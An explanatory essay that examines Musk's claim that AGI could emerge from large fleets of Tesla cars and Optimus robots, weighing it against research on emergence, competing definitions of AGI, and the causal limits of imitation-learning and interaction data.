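# Could artificial general intelligence emerge from large fleets of autonomous robots?

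## The claim and the argument behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do, or quickly learn, roughly the full range of tasks people can. Most companies trying to build one have started with existing text and images from the internet. Others expect general intelligence to come from machines that sense their physical surroundings, act on them and learn from the results. Elon Musk, the chief executive of the carmaker Tesla, has proposed an especially large version of this idea, with a fleet of many millions of self-driving cars and humanoid robots. Tesla would pool the data the machines record, use it to train a neural network (the shared model) and copy that network back to the machines. Musk argues that with enough machines, AGI could emerge as a by-product.

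### What Musk said at AI Day

Musk made the argument on 30 September 2022 at Tesla's AI Day, a recruiting event where the company showed prototypes of its humanoid robot, Optimus. L0rdCha0s, a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, published a machine-made transcript of the evening, *Tesla AI Day 2022 Transcription with Whisper*. It contains obvious mishearings, but the passages on AGI are clear enough.

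Near the end, an audience member noted that companies define AGI differently and asked for Tesla's definition and focus. Musk gave no definition. He replied that Tesla was not specifically focused on AGI, which just "seems likely to be an emergent property of what we're doing". An emergent ability, in this sense, is one that nobody designed and that appears only as a system grows. Musk reasoned that Tesla's machines would take in by far the largest stream of real-world data, which nobody could get by searching the internet because collecting it means being out among people and roads. He spoke of tens or hundreds of millions of autonomous vehicles and a comparable or larger number of humanoid robots. Given all that video, he said, the cars would "definitely" become far better than human drivers, the robots would "perhaps" become hard to tell from humans, and AGI would then emerge.

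In that answer, Musk was certain about driving, which is one skill, but hedged on everything broader. His only argument that superb driving would lead to general intelligence was the quantity and messiness of the data.

Musk had said more about data some twenty minutes earlier, when someone asked whether Tesla would build up expertise in AGI safety. He said it would if it seemed likely to contribute significantly to AGI. He then stressed the importance of "the accessible dataset" for AGI. Cars and humanoids, he said, would process petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of video and audio, as humans do. Tesla could also scan the internet, but the internet does not have hundreds of millions of cameras in the real world. He concluded that Tesla would probably have the most data and the most training power, and would probably contribute to AGI.

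This claim is more modest than the later one, because something can contribute to AGI without being its source. Musk also treated internet data as an addition to the fleet's data, so he was not claiming that robot experience alone would be enough. His point about training power is separate from the fleet, because a company can buy computing capacity without owning robots. In another answer that evening, Musk pointed to AI's progress in games, art and conversation, said it was happening independently of Tesla, and expected Tesla to benefit from it. On that account, some of the generality would come from outside Tesla.

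It is unclear whether the intelligence would reside in the fleet as a whole or in the model its robots share. Right after his remark on emergence, Musk added that humans collectively are arguably a superintelligence, and likened the internet to a nervous system for humanity. That could suggest an intelligence made up of the whole fleet, as a society can know more than any of its members. But his argument is about what a network gains by learning from a very large dataset, so the shared model is the more likely location.

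### How the machines learn

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, developers feed it an example, measure how wrong its output is, and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Each update is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the parameters, L for the error, η for the size of the step, and ∇L for the direction in which the error grows fastest. Over a vast number of updates, the network learns to handle examples like those in its data. Engineers choose the data, the measure of error and the shape of the network, but they do not write the rules it ends up following. Robotics adopted this approach late. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild AI, told Fortune (2026) that human intelligence used to drive the field and that robots can now learn from data.

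Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. A language model, for instance, learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Pretraining can help even when its task differs from the final one. At AI Day, a Tesla engineer reported gains both from larger datasets and from starting with networks first trained on auxiliary tasks.

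In imitation learning, a network trains on recorded actions, usually a person's. It receives what the person or machine sensed at a given moment, and training raises the probability it assigns to the action the person took. In 2022, Musk described the pure case, in which a network trains on a car's video paired with the driver's movements of the wheel and pedals, with no other software in between. He said Tesla had not yet reached that point. A known weakness of imitation learning is that a small error can put the machine in a situation no demonstrator recorded, where the next error is likely to be larger.

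Reinforcement learning replaces the demonstration with a reward that scores the outcome of the model's actions. Training then makes actions that led to higher total reward more likely. Since a robot has to fail often to learn this way, much of the practice takes place in simulation. TheWrap's *This Professor Has a Path Toward Human-Level AI. It Isn't LLMs* describes how Pathak gives a simulated robot a goal, lets it learn from each failure, and then moves the trained network into a physical machine. Researchers can also use the two methods in sequence. According to Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, researchers at the robotics company Physical Intelligence use reinforcement learning from experience to improve on what imitation alone achieves.

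A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction, such as a request to put a cup in the sink, and outputs robot movements. Developers commonly build one by taking a network pretrained on internet images and text and training it further on robot recordings. This matters for Musk's claim because a robot that can handle an object absent from its robot data may be able to do so because of the web pages and photographs used in pretraining. Broad ability that comes from pretraining is inherited generality, and it would be a mistake to credit the fleet with it.

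### How the claim changed

Musk had raised the idea before AI Day. In a post of 19 January 2022, reproduced by The Next Web, he suggested that Tesla could contribute to AGI because its AI "trains against the outside world", especially once Optimus arrived. Electrek, a news site on electric vehicles, reported that he was already describing Tesla's cars as robots on wheels. The post's argument has the same structure as the later one, but without the numbers or any mention of emergence.

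In 2023 Musk moved from a forecast to a claim about existing cars. Commenting on Tesla's driver-assistance software, he wrote that the company might have worked out "some aspects of AGI" and that the car had a mind, though not an enormous one. Electrek's *Elon Musk says Tesla cars now have a mind* compared the software's driving to that of a fourteen-year-old beginner on hard drugs, but still called it an achievement. Musk's remark is hard to test because he did not name the aspects he meant.

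*Elon Musk* (Ekpotu, 2026) reported that Musk predicted in a post of 4 March 2026 that Tesla would be among the companies that build AGI, and probably the first to build it in "humanoid/atom-shaping form". Atom-shaping seems to mean moving and making physical things rather than producing text or code. Molla, in *Musk says Tesla will be one of first companies to reach AGI*, called this Musk's most explicit statement tying AGI to Tesla instead of to xAI, his other AI company. The post differs from the 2022 claim because it predicts who will build AGI and what body it will have, not where AGI comes from.

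The 2026 prediction could come true even if the 2022 one failed. This could happen if xAI's language model, Grok, became generally intelligent through training on text and code, and Tesla then installed it in Optimus. Later in March, Musk himself distinguished "real-world AGI" at Tesla from "digital-world AGI" at xAI, according to the car-accessory seller Basenor's *Musk Recruits for AGI at Tesla & xAI*. If digital-world AGI is possible, general intelligence does not need a fleet, at least for work done on a computer.

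Musk's companies have since moved closer together. Teslarati's *Elon Musk handed Grok something no other AI company can get* reported in July 2026 that SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, would add its own engineering data to Grok's training. The article grouped this with driving data from Tesla and conversations from the social network X. The data argument now covers exclusive data of any sort, including rocket engineering files, which don't come from a robot's experience. At the start of December, Musk presented Groktimus, a system for operating a computer in real time. The Korean reporter 함 (2026), in *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속*, described it as a combination of Grok with Tesla's vision technology for cars and robots. If such a hybrid showed general ability, it would be difficult to trace that ability to the fleet.

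Musk has a large financial stake in the claim. Electrek's *Musk claims Tesla will 'make AGI' after years of wrong AI predictions* argued in March 2026 that Tesla's market value of about $1.5 trillion depended on investors seeing it as an AI and robotics company, at a time when its car deliveries had fallen for two years running. The article listed AI forecasts that Musk had missed and called the new one an attempt to attach Tesla to the AI boom. Other advocates of physical AI also have companies to fund. Musk's missed forecasts are a good reason to distrust his dates, but they have little bearing on the idea that data from robots can produce general intelligence, which people without Tesla shares also believe.

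### Others who start from the physical world

The humanoid maker 1X comes closest to Musk's position. When it announced a research laboratory in June 2026, 1X (2026) set out a recipe that begins with web media, first-person video, simulation, recordings of remote-controlled robots, and data from its own NEO robots. The company would then deploy robots to collect more data and practise by reinforcement learning, which would yield an "abundance of data" and finally "physical AI". Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told Koetsier, in *1X Launches Humanoid Robot World Model Lab*, that nobody can fine-tune their way to AGI. He meant that physical data belongs in pretraining, whereas developers usually add it at the end, though 1X's recipe also includes web media from the start.

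Pathak holds that physical action is the foundation of intelligence and that language should come afterwards, as it did in evolution. He thinks a model could read every physics textbook without grasping what happens when someone drops a ball. In line with this view, *Building the general-purpose robotic brain* (Skild AI, 2025) describes the company's aim as AGI for the real world, with one model for any robot and any task. But Pathak does not accept Tesla's route. *Building one AI brain for every robot* (Heath, 2026) summarises an interview in which he explained why Tesla's self-driving data would not help Optimus to generalise. This objection is awkward for Musk because Pathak shares his starting point and because the cars are the part of the fleet that already exists in large numbers.

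Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, is often counted on the same side, but his proposal concerns the kind of data and the kind of prediction, not robots specifically. His company, AMI Labs, declares that real intelligence "does not start in language. It starts in the world." He works on world models, which learn to predict what happens next, often given an action, so that a machine can compare actions before taking one. Images, video, audio and scientific measurements would all serve as data, and much of that is available without robots. At an event reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun dismissed the expectation that language models will reach human-level intelligence. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and co-founder of World Labs, makes the still weaker claim that spatial intelligence is AI's next frontier, in a 2025 post that CNIL's *From language models to world models* quotes.

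Tan and Jaiswal (2023) make the most direct academic argument in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*. They define embodiment as engagement with an environment through sensing and movement, and argue that AGI cannot emerge without it. They write that a sentence gives one interpretation of a scene and leaves most of the scene out, and that even an abstract plan has to respect what a body can do in a particular place. They add that because no agreed test for AGI exists, only long, uncontrolled trials of a robot in the real world would convince most researchers. This argument about testing concerns how people would recognise AGI, and it could be right even if the system had learned everything from text. Their definition of embodiment also includes virtual environments, so a simulated body would meet it, and their argument that AGI needs embodiment does not establish that it needs a fleet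 of physical robots.

Joel Jang, a researcher at the chipmaker Nvidia writing in a personal capacity, accepts the goal but rejects robot fleets as the way to reach it. In *World Models and the Data Problem in Robotics* (2026), he calls human experience the only scalable path to what he terms physical AGI. If he is right, the useful recordings will come from people going about their work, and a company could gather them before selling any robots.

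### The argument in five premises

Musk never set the argument out step by step. Filling in what he left unsaid, it needs the following:

1. Fleets will hold the largest store of data that the internet lacks.
2. A fleet can turn that data into a better shared model.
3. Doing well on that data requires general understanding.
4. With enough scale, general abilities appear that nobody designed.
5. Fleets supply something decisive that training in data centres does not.

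The first premise is a forecast about both the quantity and the kind of data that robots will collect. Cars are much closer to fulfilling it than humanoids are. Musk said in October 2026 that Optimus still lacked the training data it needed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Musk says training Tesla's Optimus robots is like raising a toddler*). Quantity alone would not be enough, since a million recordings of the same empty motorway add little to the first thousand.

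Tesla's engineers offered support for the second premise in 2022, when they reported that larger datasets produced better networks for driving perception. Musk's argument also requires that improvement to carry over from one kind of machine to another, and Pathak disagrees with him on this point.

The argument moves from skill to generality in its third and fourth premises, which are easy to confuse. The third is that mastering a task such as driving requires broad understanding. For example, a driver who sees a ball roll into the road expects a child to follow, which draws on knowledge of children. There may be enough cases like this to make driving impossible to master without broad understanding, or a network may be able to rely on many narrower regularities, such as slowing down for balls. The fourth premise is that training on more data will produce mastery. Even if mastery does require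 general understanding, more data might still leave the network with persistent errors in rare situations. Musk needs both premises. The first two alone lead only to a fleet of excellent drivers and competent factory hands, with specialised skill in the range of tasks covered by the training data and little gain outside it.

A fleet's shared model also trains in a data centre, so the fifth premise should contrast data that only deployed machines can collect with data that a developer can scrape, buy, film or simulate without them. In its strong form, the premise makes fleet data necessary for AGI, which would rule out Musk's own "digital-world AGI" if that phrase means general intelligence in the full sense. A weaker form, closer to his words in 2022, requires only that fleet data bring general intelligence sooner or add abilities that other training leaves out. The weaker form is more plausible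 and harder to refute. To support it, someone would have to compare models trained with and without the fleet's data and find gains well beyond driving and handling objects.

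## Emergence, general intelligence and specialised competence

Musk predicts that AGI will be an emergent property of Tesla's fleet. Physicists, philosophers and machine-learning researchers all use "emergent" differently, and AI researchers disagree about what AGI is. The prediction therefore ranges from fairly safe to very ambitious, depending on which meanings are used.

### What "emergent" can mean

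The scientific use of the word "emergence" owes much to the physicist Philip Anderson. In *More Is Different* (1972), he accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could work out from those laws how large systems behave. For example, physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity thirty years before they explained it. By the same reasoning, a very large fleet of robots may do things that small fleets give no hint of. This is no reason to expect intelligence in particular, and Anderson himself doubted that his cases from physics had a useful parallel in biology or culture.

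In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) calls a property strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the truths about it from truths about the parts, even in principle. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case. A property is weakly emergent if it is merely unexpected, given the principles that govern the parts. Musk's claim does not require strong emergence, because AGI is usually defined by what a system can do, and everything a neural network does follows from its parameters and inputs by arithmetic.

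Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, dismisses strong emergence as "uncomfortably like magic" and defines weak emergence more exactly. A property is weakly emergent if it follows from a system's rules and outside conditions but can be derived only by simulating the system step by step. His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their eight neighbours are alive. The rule can be stated in one sentence, but for some five-cell starting patterns the only known way to find out what happens is to run the game.

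Training a neural network looks similar. The update rule fits on one line, but nobody can work out from the rule and the data what the finished network will be able to do without training it. If AGI came out of fleet training, it would probably be weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, but so would a minor quirk such as braking oddly at roundabouts. Weak emergence concerns how people would find out about an ability and has no bearing on how likely the ability is to appear.

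In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) distinguish two kinds of emergence by where the new structure comes from. In "knowledge-out" emergence, simple parts produce complex structure by interacting, as when a crystal forms. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system absorbs structure from a complex environment. A fleet's shared model would be of the second kind, because roads, objects and people would supply the structure. More cars would therefore help only if they recorded something new. Krakauer and colleagues also think that establishing emergence in a trained system requires more than good performance. It requires evidence that the network has formed new, compressed internal representations that explain the performance.

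The machine-learning sense is the closest to Musk's. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. One of the paper's examples gives some support to Musk's optimism. Even the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 could not reliably beat chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a broadly similar design and about three times as many parameters.

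There are two difficulties in applying this to a fleet. First, Wei and colleagues plotted abilities against computing power and number of parameters, but not against the amount of training data, which is what a fleet is supposed to increase. Second, they define emergent abilities as ones that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. A forecast that AGI will emerge therefore cannot rest on a trend observed in smaller fleets. It has to rest on an analogy with other systems that gained unexpected abilities as they grew. This also makes the forecast hard to refute, since a supporter can always attribute a disappointing result to the fleet still being too small.

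### Whether the sudden jumps are real

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the models. Suppose that a model's error on a single step falls smoothly as its number of parameters N grows, following L(N) = (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The probability of getting one step right is then p = e^(−L(N)), which rises smoothly too. But if a task has k steps, and the model earns credit only when all of them are right, its chance of success is about p^k. With 20 steps, this gives:

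| Chance of success at each step | Average number of steps right | Chance that the whole task succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16.0 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 18.0 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19.0 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% |

If a robot must complete 20 steps to clear a table, raising its reliability at each step from 90% to 99% means fewer than two extra correct steps on average, but raises its success rate for the whole job from 12% to 82%. A company that published only the success rate for the whole job might report that table-clearing had emerged, when the robot had become more reliable at things it could already do. The change would still matter a great deal to the owner, because the robot used to finish only about one job in eight.

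The formula assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that this is false for language models, though the resulting curves resemble the published ones. It is also false for robots, because a dropped plate can ruin every later step unless the robot notices and picks it up.

They also rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct string of digits, and the sudden improvement became gradual. Larger sets of test questions showed that even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests for language models, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

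Later work has restored part of the original claim. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reported that performance on some exams rose sharply once a model's pretraining error fell below a threshold, even under continuous scores. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small networks that differed only in their random seed, which sets details such as the starting parameters, and tested them on adding longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes, the networks split into a group that could do it and a group that could not, even under a continuous score. The proportion that succeeded rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained one network at each size could therefore see a real jump even though the odds of success rose smoothly.

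*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined small language models during training, using models with 14 million to 410 million parameters and ten random seeds at each size. Abilities such as continuing a repeated sequence appeared abruptly and at unpredictable times, though on average earlier in larger models. The jumps coincided with changes in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a network draws on. When the researchers copied attention patterns from after a jump into a version of the network saved just before it, most of the ability appeared. This is good evidence that the jumps came from changes inside the network and not from the way the abilities were scored.

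The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all of them. It leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly suggests that a claim of emergence is stronger if it survives changes of metric, test subset and prompt, as well as a check on the mechanism.

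The experiments that restored the claim show that narrow skills, such as adding numbers, copying sequences and answering exam questions, can arrive suddenly, but this is far from showing that general intelligence can. One experiment by Zhao and colleagues comes closer to Musk's argument because it varied the data. They partly reset a small language model and trained it further on news mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. When the questions made up 5% of the mix, most of the 80 runs failed even to answer in the right format. At 10% the runs split into two groups, and above 20% all of them learned the format. The skill appeared once the mix contained enough examples of it. By analogy, more driving data should produce better driving, but the experiment gives no reason to expect it to produce anything else.

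Musk's claim could still hold if general ability built up slowly from the fleet's data without anyone having designed it. Krakauer and colleagues do not think emergence has to be abrupt. This gradual version is easier to test, because sufficiently fine measurements should then show that the abilities of models trained on data from today's smaller fleets have broadened somewhat.

### The fleet, the shared model or a single robot

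For the fleet as a whole to be intelligent, the machines together would have to solve problems that none of them could solve alone. In the transcript by L0rdCha0s, Musk compares the fleet with humanity and emphasises how fast people exchange data. He contrasts slow letters with the internet, which gives anyone access to almost all human knowledge. To resemble humanity in this respect, the machines would need to exchange information directly, divide up work and build on one another's results. The learning process Musk described includes none of this. A million copies of one network also have the same gaps in their knowledge, unlike people in a society, who know different things.

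Musk's reasoning mostly implies that the intelligence would be in the shared model. If so, the trained network should be able to handle tasks very different from anything in the robots' recordings, even after it is separated from the robots. They would have supplied the experience, but a data centre could then run the general intelligence without them.

A single robot would have to show general ability using only the computer, sensors and memory it carries. Musk's expectation that humanoids will become hard to tell from people fits this reading, which requires a robot to learn quickly and remember what it learns. A person shown a new job in the morning can often do it by the afternoon and still remember it a week later. A robot whose neural network changes only when the company sends an update cannot learn like that unless it has another form of lasting memory.

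If the shared model lacked general ability, a single robot running a copy of it would be unlikely to have much either. The fleet could still be generally intelligent as a collective, but anyone arguing this would need to explain how the robots cooperate, which Musk did not do.

### Competing definitions of AGI

If artificial general intelligence literally means a system that can do, or quickly learn, the full range of tasks people can, it would have to cook and fix pipes as well as write and calculate. Many published definitions require less and leave out physical tasks.

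*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten equally weighted areas and adapts tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-5 scored 57% overall and scored zero on storing new long-term memories. The test excludes motor skills and touch because it is meant to measure the mind, not its sensors and actuators.

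A model trained only on a fleet's recordings would do badly on this scale. Full marks for visual processing, auditory processing and speed would give it only 30%, and it would be unlikely to get full marks because the auditory tests include judging music and the speed tests include reading. The other 70% covers areas such as mathematics, writing and general knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues also measure an individual's abilities rather than the combined abilities of many people, so their definition suits the shared model or a single robot better than the collective.

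Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework, first presented in 2023, grades how well a system performs separately from how broad its abilities are. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the framework requires a general system to have cognitive abilities and metacognitive ones, such as knowing when to ask a person for clarification. Physical abilities make a system more general but are not required. Training on robot data could therefore broaden a system that already met the standard, but skill with objects would not be enough to meet it. The researchers Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the framework divides systems only into "narrow" and "general", and proposed five levels of breadth. A finer scale like theirs is a fairer measure of robots, because it could register progress from one household task to fifty.

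Other definitions of AGI measure the share of human work that machines can do. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Physical tasks count if this covers the whole economy, but not if it covers only work done at a computer. Musk's claim is strongest under the whole-economy version, since cars and humanoids are meant for driving, warehouse and factory jobs. Even then, "most" work would probably include a good deal of office work, for which driving data is little help. Many narrow machines could also do a large share of the work together without any of them being general. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this problem by separating human-level AI from what they call economy-level AI.

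François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, taking into account what a system knew at the start, how much experience it has had and how different the new tasks are from the old. Physical tasks can count, depending on the range of tasks considered. Skill alone counts for little, because a developer can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data.

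Chollet's definition is the least favourable to Musk, whose argument starts from having more data than anyone else. If a car needs billions of kilometres to drive well, its driving is weak evidence of intelligence in this sense. Musk's claim could still hold if that experience produced a model that could then learn very different tasks from a handful of examples, so the test would be how much data the model needed for each new task.

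Krakauer and colleagues similarly describe intelligence as doing "more with less". They contrast a mathematician, who can explain many things with a few ideas, with "a vast assemblage of diverse calculators". In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) replies that most human expertise looks more like the assemblage. He cites an experiment in which people read a story whose solution also solved a medical puzzle. Without a hint that the story was relevant, only 3 of 15 solved the puzzle. Surgeons' skill often fails to carry over to closely related procedures, and neurologists do poorly at diagnosing heart cases. Kilov concludes that if people count as intelligent, so could an "archipelago of experts", a system made of millions of specialised modules with no unifying principles.

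If Kilov is right, a fleet that kept adding skills could become generally intelligent without ever discovering deep principles. His evidence shows that the standard set by Krakauer and colleagues would exclude much of what people do. But it mostly concerns whether expertise transfers immediately to other fields, and a neurologist who is poor at cardiology can still learn to cook or drive with modest practice. A fleet with many separate skills would need a similar ability to learn new ones with little practice. Otherwise, it could do only the tasks for which its developers had already collected data.

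### Three hard cases

A robot can combine specialised competence with inherited generality. For example, it might fold laundry expertly because of its robot training and chat about history because its model first learned from the web. Even if fleet data improved a model's abilities well beyond driving and handling objects, the gains might come from the combination of fleet and web data, since fleet data could have that effect only on a model that has learned from the web first.

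Suppose a car drives well in a country where it has never been, with unfamiliar signs, traffic on the other side of the road and different uses of the horn. If the company first trained the model on local recordings, the country was no longer new to it. Otherwise, the car has generalised impressively, but only within driving, so this is still specialised competence. The car would count as more intelligent under Chollet's definition if it worked out local customs from a few hours of watching other drivers. Failure would also be weak evidence about general intelligence, because skilled people can struggle to adapt too. Kilov cites a study in which more expert bridge players found it harder to adapt to arbitrary changes in the rules.

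A robot that folds an unfamiliar garment is harder to classify. If it trained on shirts and the new garment is a shirt in another colour, it has shown no new ability. If the garment is a kimono, the robot has to find the sleeves, plan the folds and control the cloth. Its ability to recognise sleeves might come from photographs on the web, while its control of the cloth probably comes from robot recordings. Its success would then come only partly from robot data, and would still be limited to handling objects. The robot's ability would start to look general if the same training also helped it learn to pack a suitcase or wire a plug with much less practice.

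A robot that can explain a joke because its base model was trained on internet text has inherited its generality, since the base model could have explained the joke without a body. The robot would still get full credit under definitions based on performance, which cover what a system can do regardless of how it learned to do it. A generally intelligent Grok installed in Optimus would also qualify, however little the fleet had contributed. The generality would not be wholly inherited if training on robot data had made the model better at explaining jokes, perhaps ones about people slipping or misjudging the weight of a box. Physical experience would then have improved the model's language ability, if only slightly.

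## How real-world interaction data differs from internet text

Musk's first premise is that a fleet will record things the internet lacks. Internet text contains what people chose to write down, while a robot's log contains what its sensors picked up, what the robot did and what happened next. A log with all three parts is interaction data. It is a sequence o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, o₂, …, where each o is an observation and each a is an action, and the results of an action appear in later observations.

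*Physical AI* (2026), a survey from Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives the example of a drawer. A picture is enough for learning to recognise a drawer, but learning to open it also requires the motor commands, the moments of contact and the resulting motion. The survey treats the command and the measured movement as separate entries because a robot may try to pull a drawer out by 30 centimetres, only for it to stick after five.

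### Four kinds of data

"Real-world data" can mean at least four things, which differ in who chose the actions and why.

| Kind of data | Who chose the actions | Example from a car | Example from a humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive video | Other people, whose exact movements and forces go unrecorded | Film of the surrounding traffic | Film of people working nearby |
| Recordings of an operator | A person controlling the machine | A driver's steering and braking | The movements of someone controlling the robot remotely |
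| The machine's own attempts | The model, in order to do a task | A trip with the software in control | A failed attempt to fold a shirt |
| Deliberate experiments | The model or a researcher, in order to find something out | Braking on a test track to measure grip | Tilting a box to judge its weight |

Most car data belongs to the first two kinds. Cameras passively film other road users, and when a person drives, the car also records how a competent driver uses a few controls, mainly the steering wheel and pedals. The car records its own attempts only when its software is driving. Experiments on public roads, such as braking sharply to see how the driver behind reacts, are rare because they are dangerous.

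Humanoid robots could produce richer data because they can push, twist, lift or drop things, and many such experiments are cheap and safe. In the AI Day transcript by L0rdCha0s, a Tesla engineer says Optimus has 28 basic degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving), plus those of its hands. So far, however, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) note in *BPP* that robot datasets come mainly from remote operators giving near-expert demonstrations, so they contain few mistakes and few examples of recovering from them.

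Tesla said in 2022 that it was collecting data and training networks for Optimus by the same process it used for its cars. That process can transfer to a robot more easily than the driving data can. Video from a car may help a robot recognise objects, but a record of steering and braking contains nothing about how hard to grip a cup.

### Learning the wrong cause

A machine that acts can learn what its actions cause, as well as which things occur together, which a network can learn just by watching. Statisticians write P(Y | X) for the probability of Y when someone observes X, and P(Y | do(X)) for its probability when someone makes X happen. These probabilities can differ widely. For example, people carrying umbrellas often have wet shoes, but handing out umbrellas does not make shoes wet.

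*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard driving example of extra information making a network perform worse. Two networks learn to drive by copying the same person. The first receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second receives the same images with the dashboard hidden. Because the light almost perfectly indicates braking in the recordings, the first network learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded driver's actions very well, but on the road it fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after braking has begun. The second network has to rely on images of the pedestrian instead, and it drives well.

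De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in five simulated tasks, including a hopping robot and the video game Pong, by adding the previous action to the network's input. All the networks predicted the expert's recorded actions almost perfectly, but those given the previous action did worse when they controlled the task. Some needed many more demonstrations to catch up, and others never did. The paper also cites an earlier driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network given the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one without it, but had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

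Letting the network attempt the task itself solved much of the problem. The researchers trained a network that could ignore any chosen set of inputs, tested it with different sets, and favoured those that earned more reward. In the two simplest tasks, a few dozen attempts were enough to identify the true causes of the expert's actions. This supports Musk's view, because a fleet that drives itself can collect information that recordings of human drivers leave out.

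*Physical AI* gives a mathematical reason to expect the same. Suppose a network that copies an expert makes mistakes at rate ε in situations like those in the recordings. Because these mistakes compound, its shortfall from the expert's performance over T steps can grow as fast as εT². If an expert also labels the situations the machine gets itself into, the shortfall can grow only in proportion to T, under certain assumptions. Doubling the length of a trip would then double the shortfall, whereas pure copying could quadruple it.

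The attempts can take place in simulation. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compared an imitation-trained driving model with one trained by self-play, in which simulated drivers practise among copies of themselves. The imitation-trained model had too few examples of the dangerous moments before a stop and never learned to slow down for a car stopping ahead, while the self-play model learned to do so through trial and error.

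Recent driving networks still learn false causes. In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested SparseDrive, an imitation-trained network, by deleting detected objects one at a time and measuring how far its planned path moved. On average, objects that could physically affect the car had 9.5 times as much influence as objects that could not. But in some frames, deleting an irrelevant object moved the path as much as deleting a real hazard. Removing the irrelevant objects changed the standard error scores by less than 0.1 metres, so a company relying on those scores would probably miss the problem.

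A larger fleet would correct some of these errors. If drivers in one town slow down beside a particular building because of a hidden junction, recordings from other towns will show that such buildings don't matter. But more recordings of the same kind would not help when a coincidence holds everywhere in the data, as with the brake light. Guo and colleagues point out that the statistics of such data are not enough to tell cause from coincidence.

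Robots that use memory have a similar problem. In one simulation by Mark and colleagues, a robot had to enter a seven-digit code on buttons that changed places between trials. Extra training in counting button presses made the network better at tracking the count in new recordings of the expert. On the robot's own attempts, however, the network tracked the count correctly only 18% of the time, compared with 86% without the extra training, and the robot's success rate fell from 56% to 19%. Mark and colleagues conclude that expert recordings cover too few of the histories a robot can encounter. They instead used a vision-language model, pretrained on internet data, to pick out the important past moments. On real robots, this raised success rates by 70% over the best alternative, so internet data made up for a gap in robot data.

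### What a model can learn without acting

A model can learn something about causes without acting during training. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network only to copy an expert. The expert first changed each of five variables in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to raise a chosen variable as far as possible. In the training examples, variable D never affected variable E. In the test, D was the main influence on E, and the network could now experiment for itself. It copied the expert's method, discovered the new link and came close to the best possible score.

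The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. It had to learn from four worked examples how to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined a reward. It succeeded even when the correct property had never been the answer in the examples, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

Both models learned from other people's experiments. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the results in a scientific paper are still experimental data for someone who only reads the paper. They also accept that learning by acting can be much more effective. Their models still had to experiment at test time, and the causal systems were small and had no feedback loops.

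This reply poses a problem for Musk's first premise. The internet contains many descriptions of experiments with explanations, from laboratory reports to accounts of how someone fixed a boiler. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) argues that language models absorb real causal structure from scientific text because its writers understood the causes. A driver's log contains few experiments and no explanations, so an hour of ordinary driving may teach a model less about causes than an hour of reading.

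Nor is it enough to add some experiments to a large store of observations. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, built artificial worlds in which two quantities tended to move in opposite directions although raising the first actually raised the second. Small models then had to predict the effect of raising the first. The result depended on the evidence in front of them:

| Evidence shown to the model | Right direction (of 50 worlds) | Wrong direction | Little or no effect predicted |
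|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 29 | 14 |
| Half observations, half experiments | 18 | 19 | 13 |
| Experiments only | 41 | 4 | 5 |

When Xun deleted the observations at test time, the model trained on mixed evidence mostly got the direction right. A fleet's few experiments could similarly be lost among its ordinary driving, but tiny models in artificial worlds are weak evidence for this.

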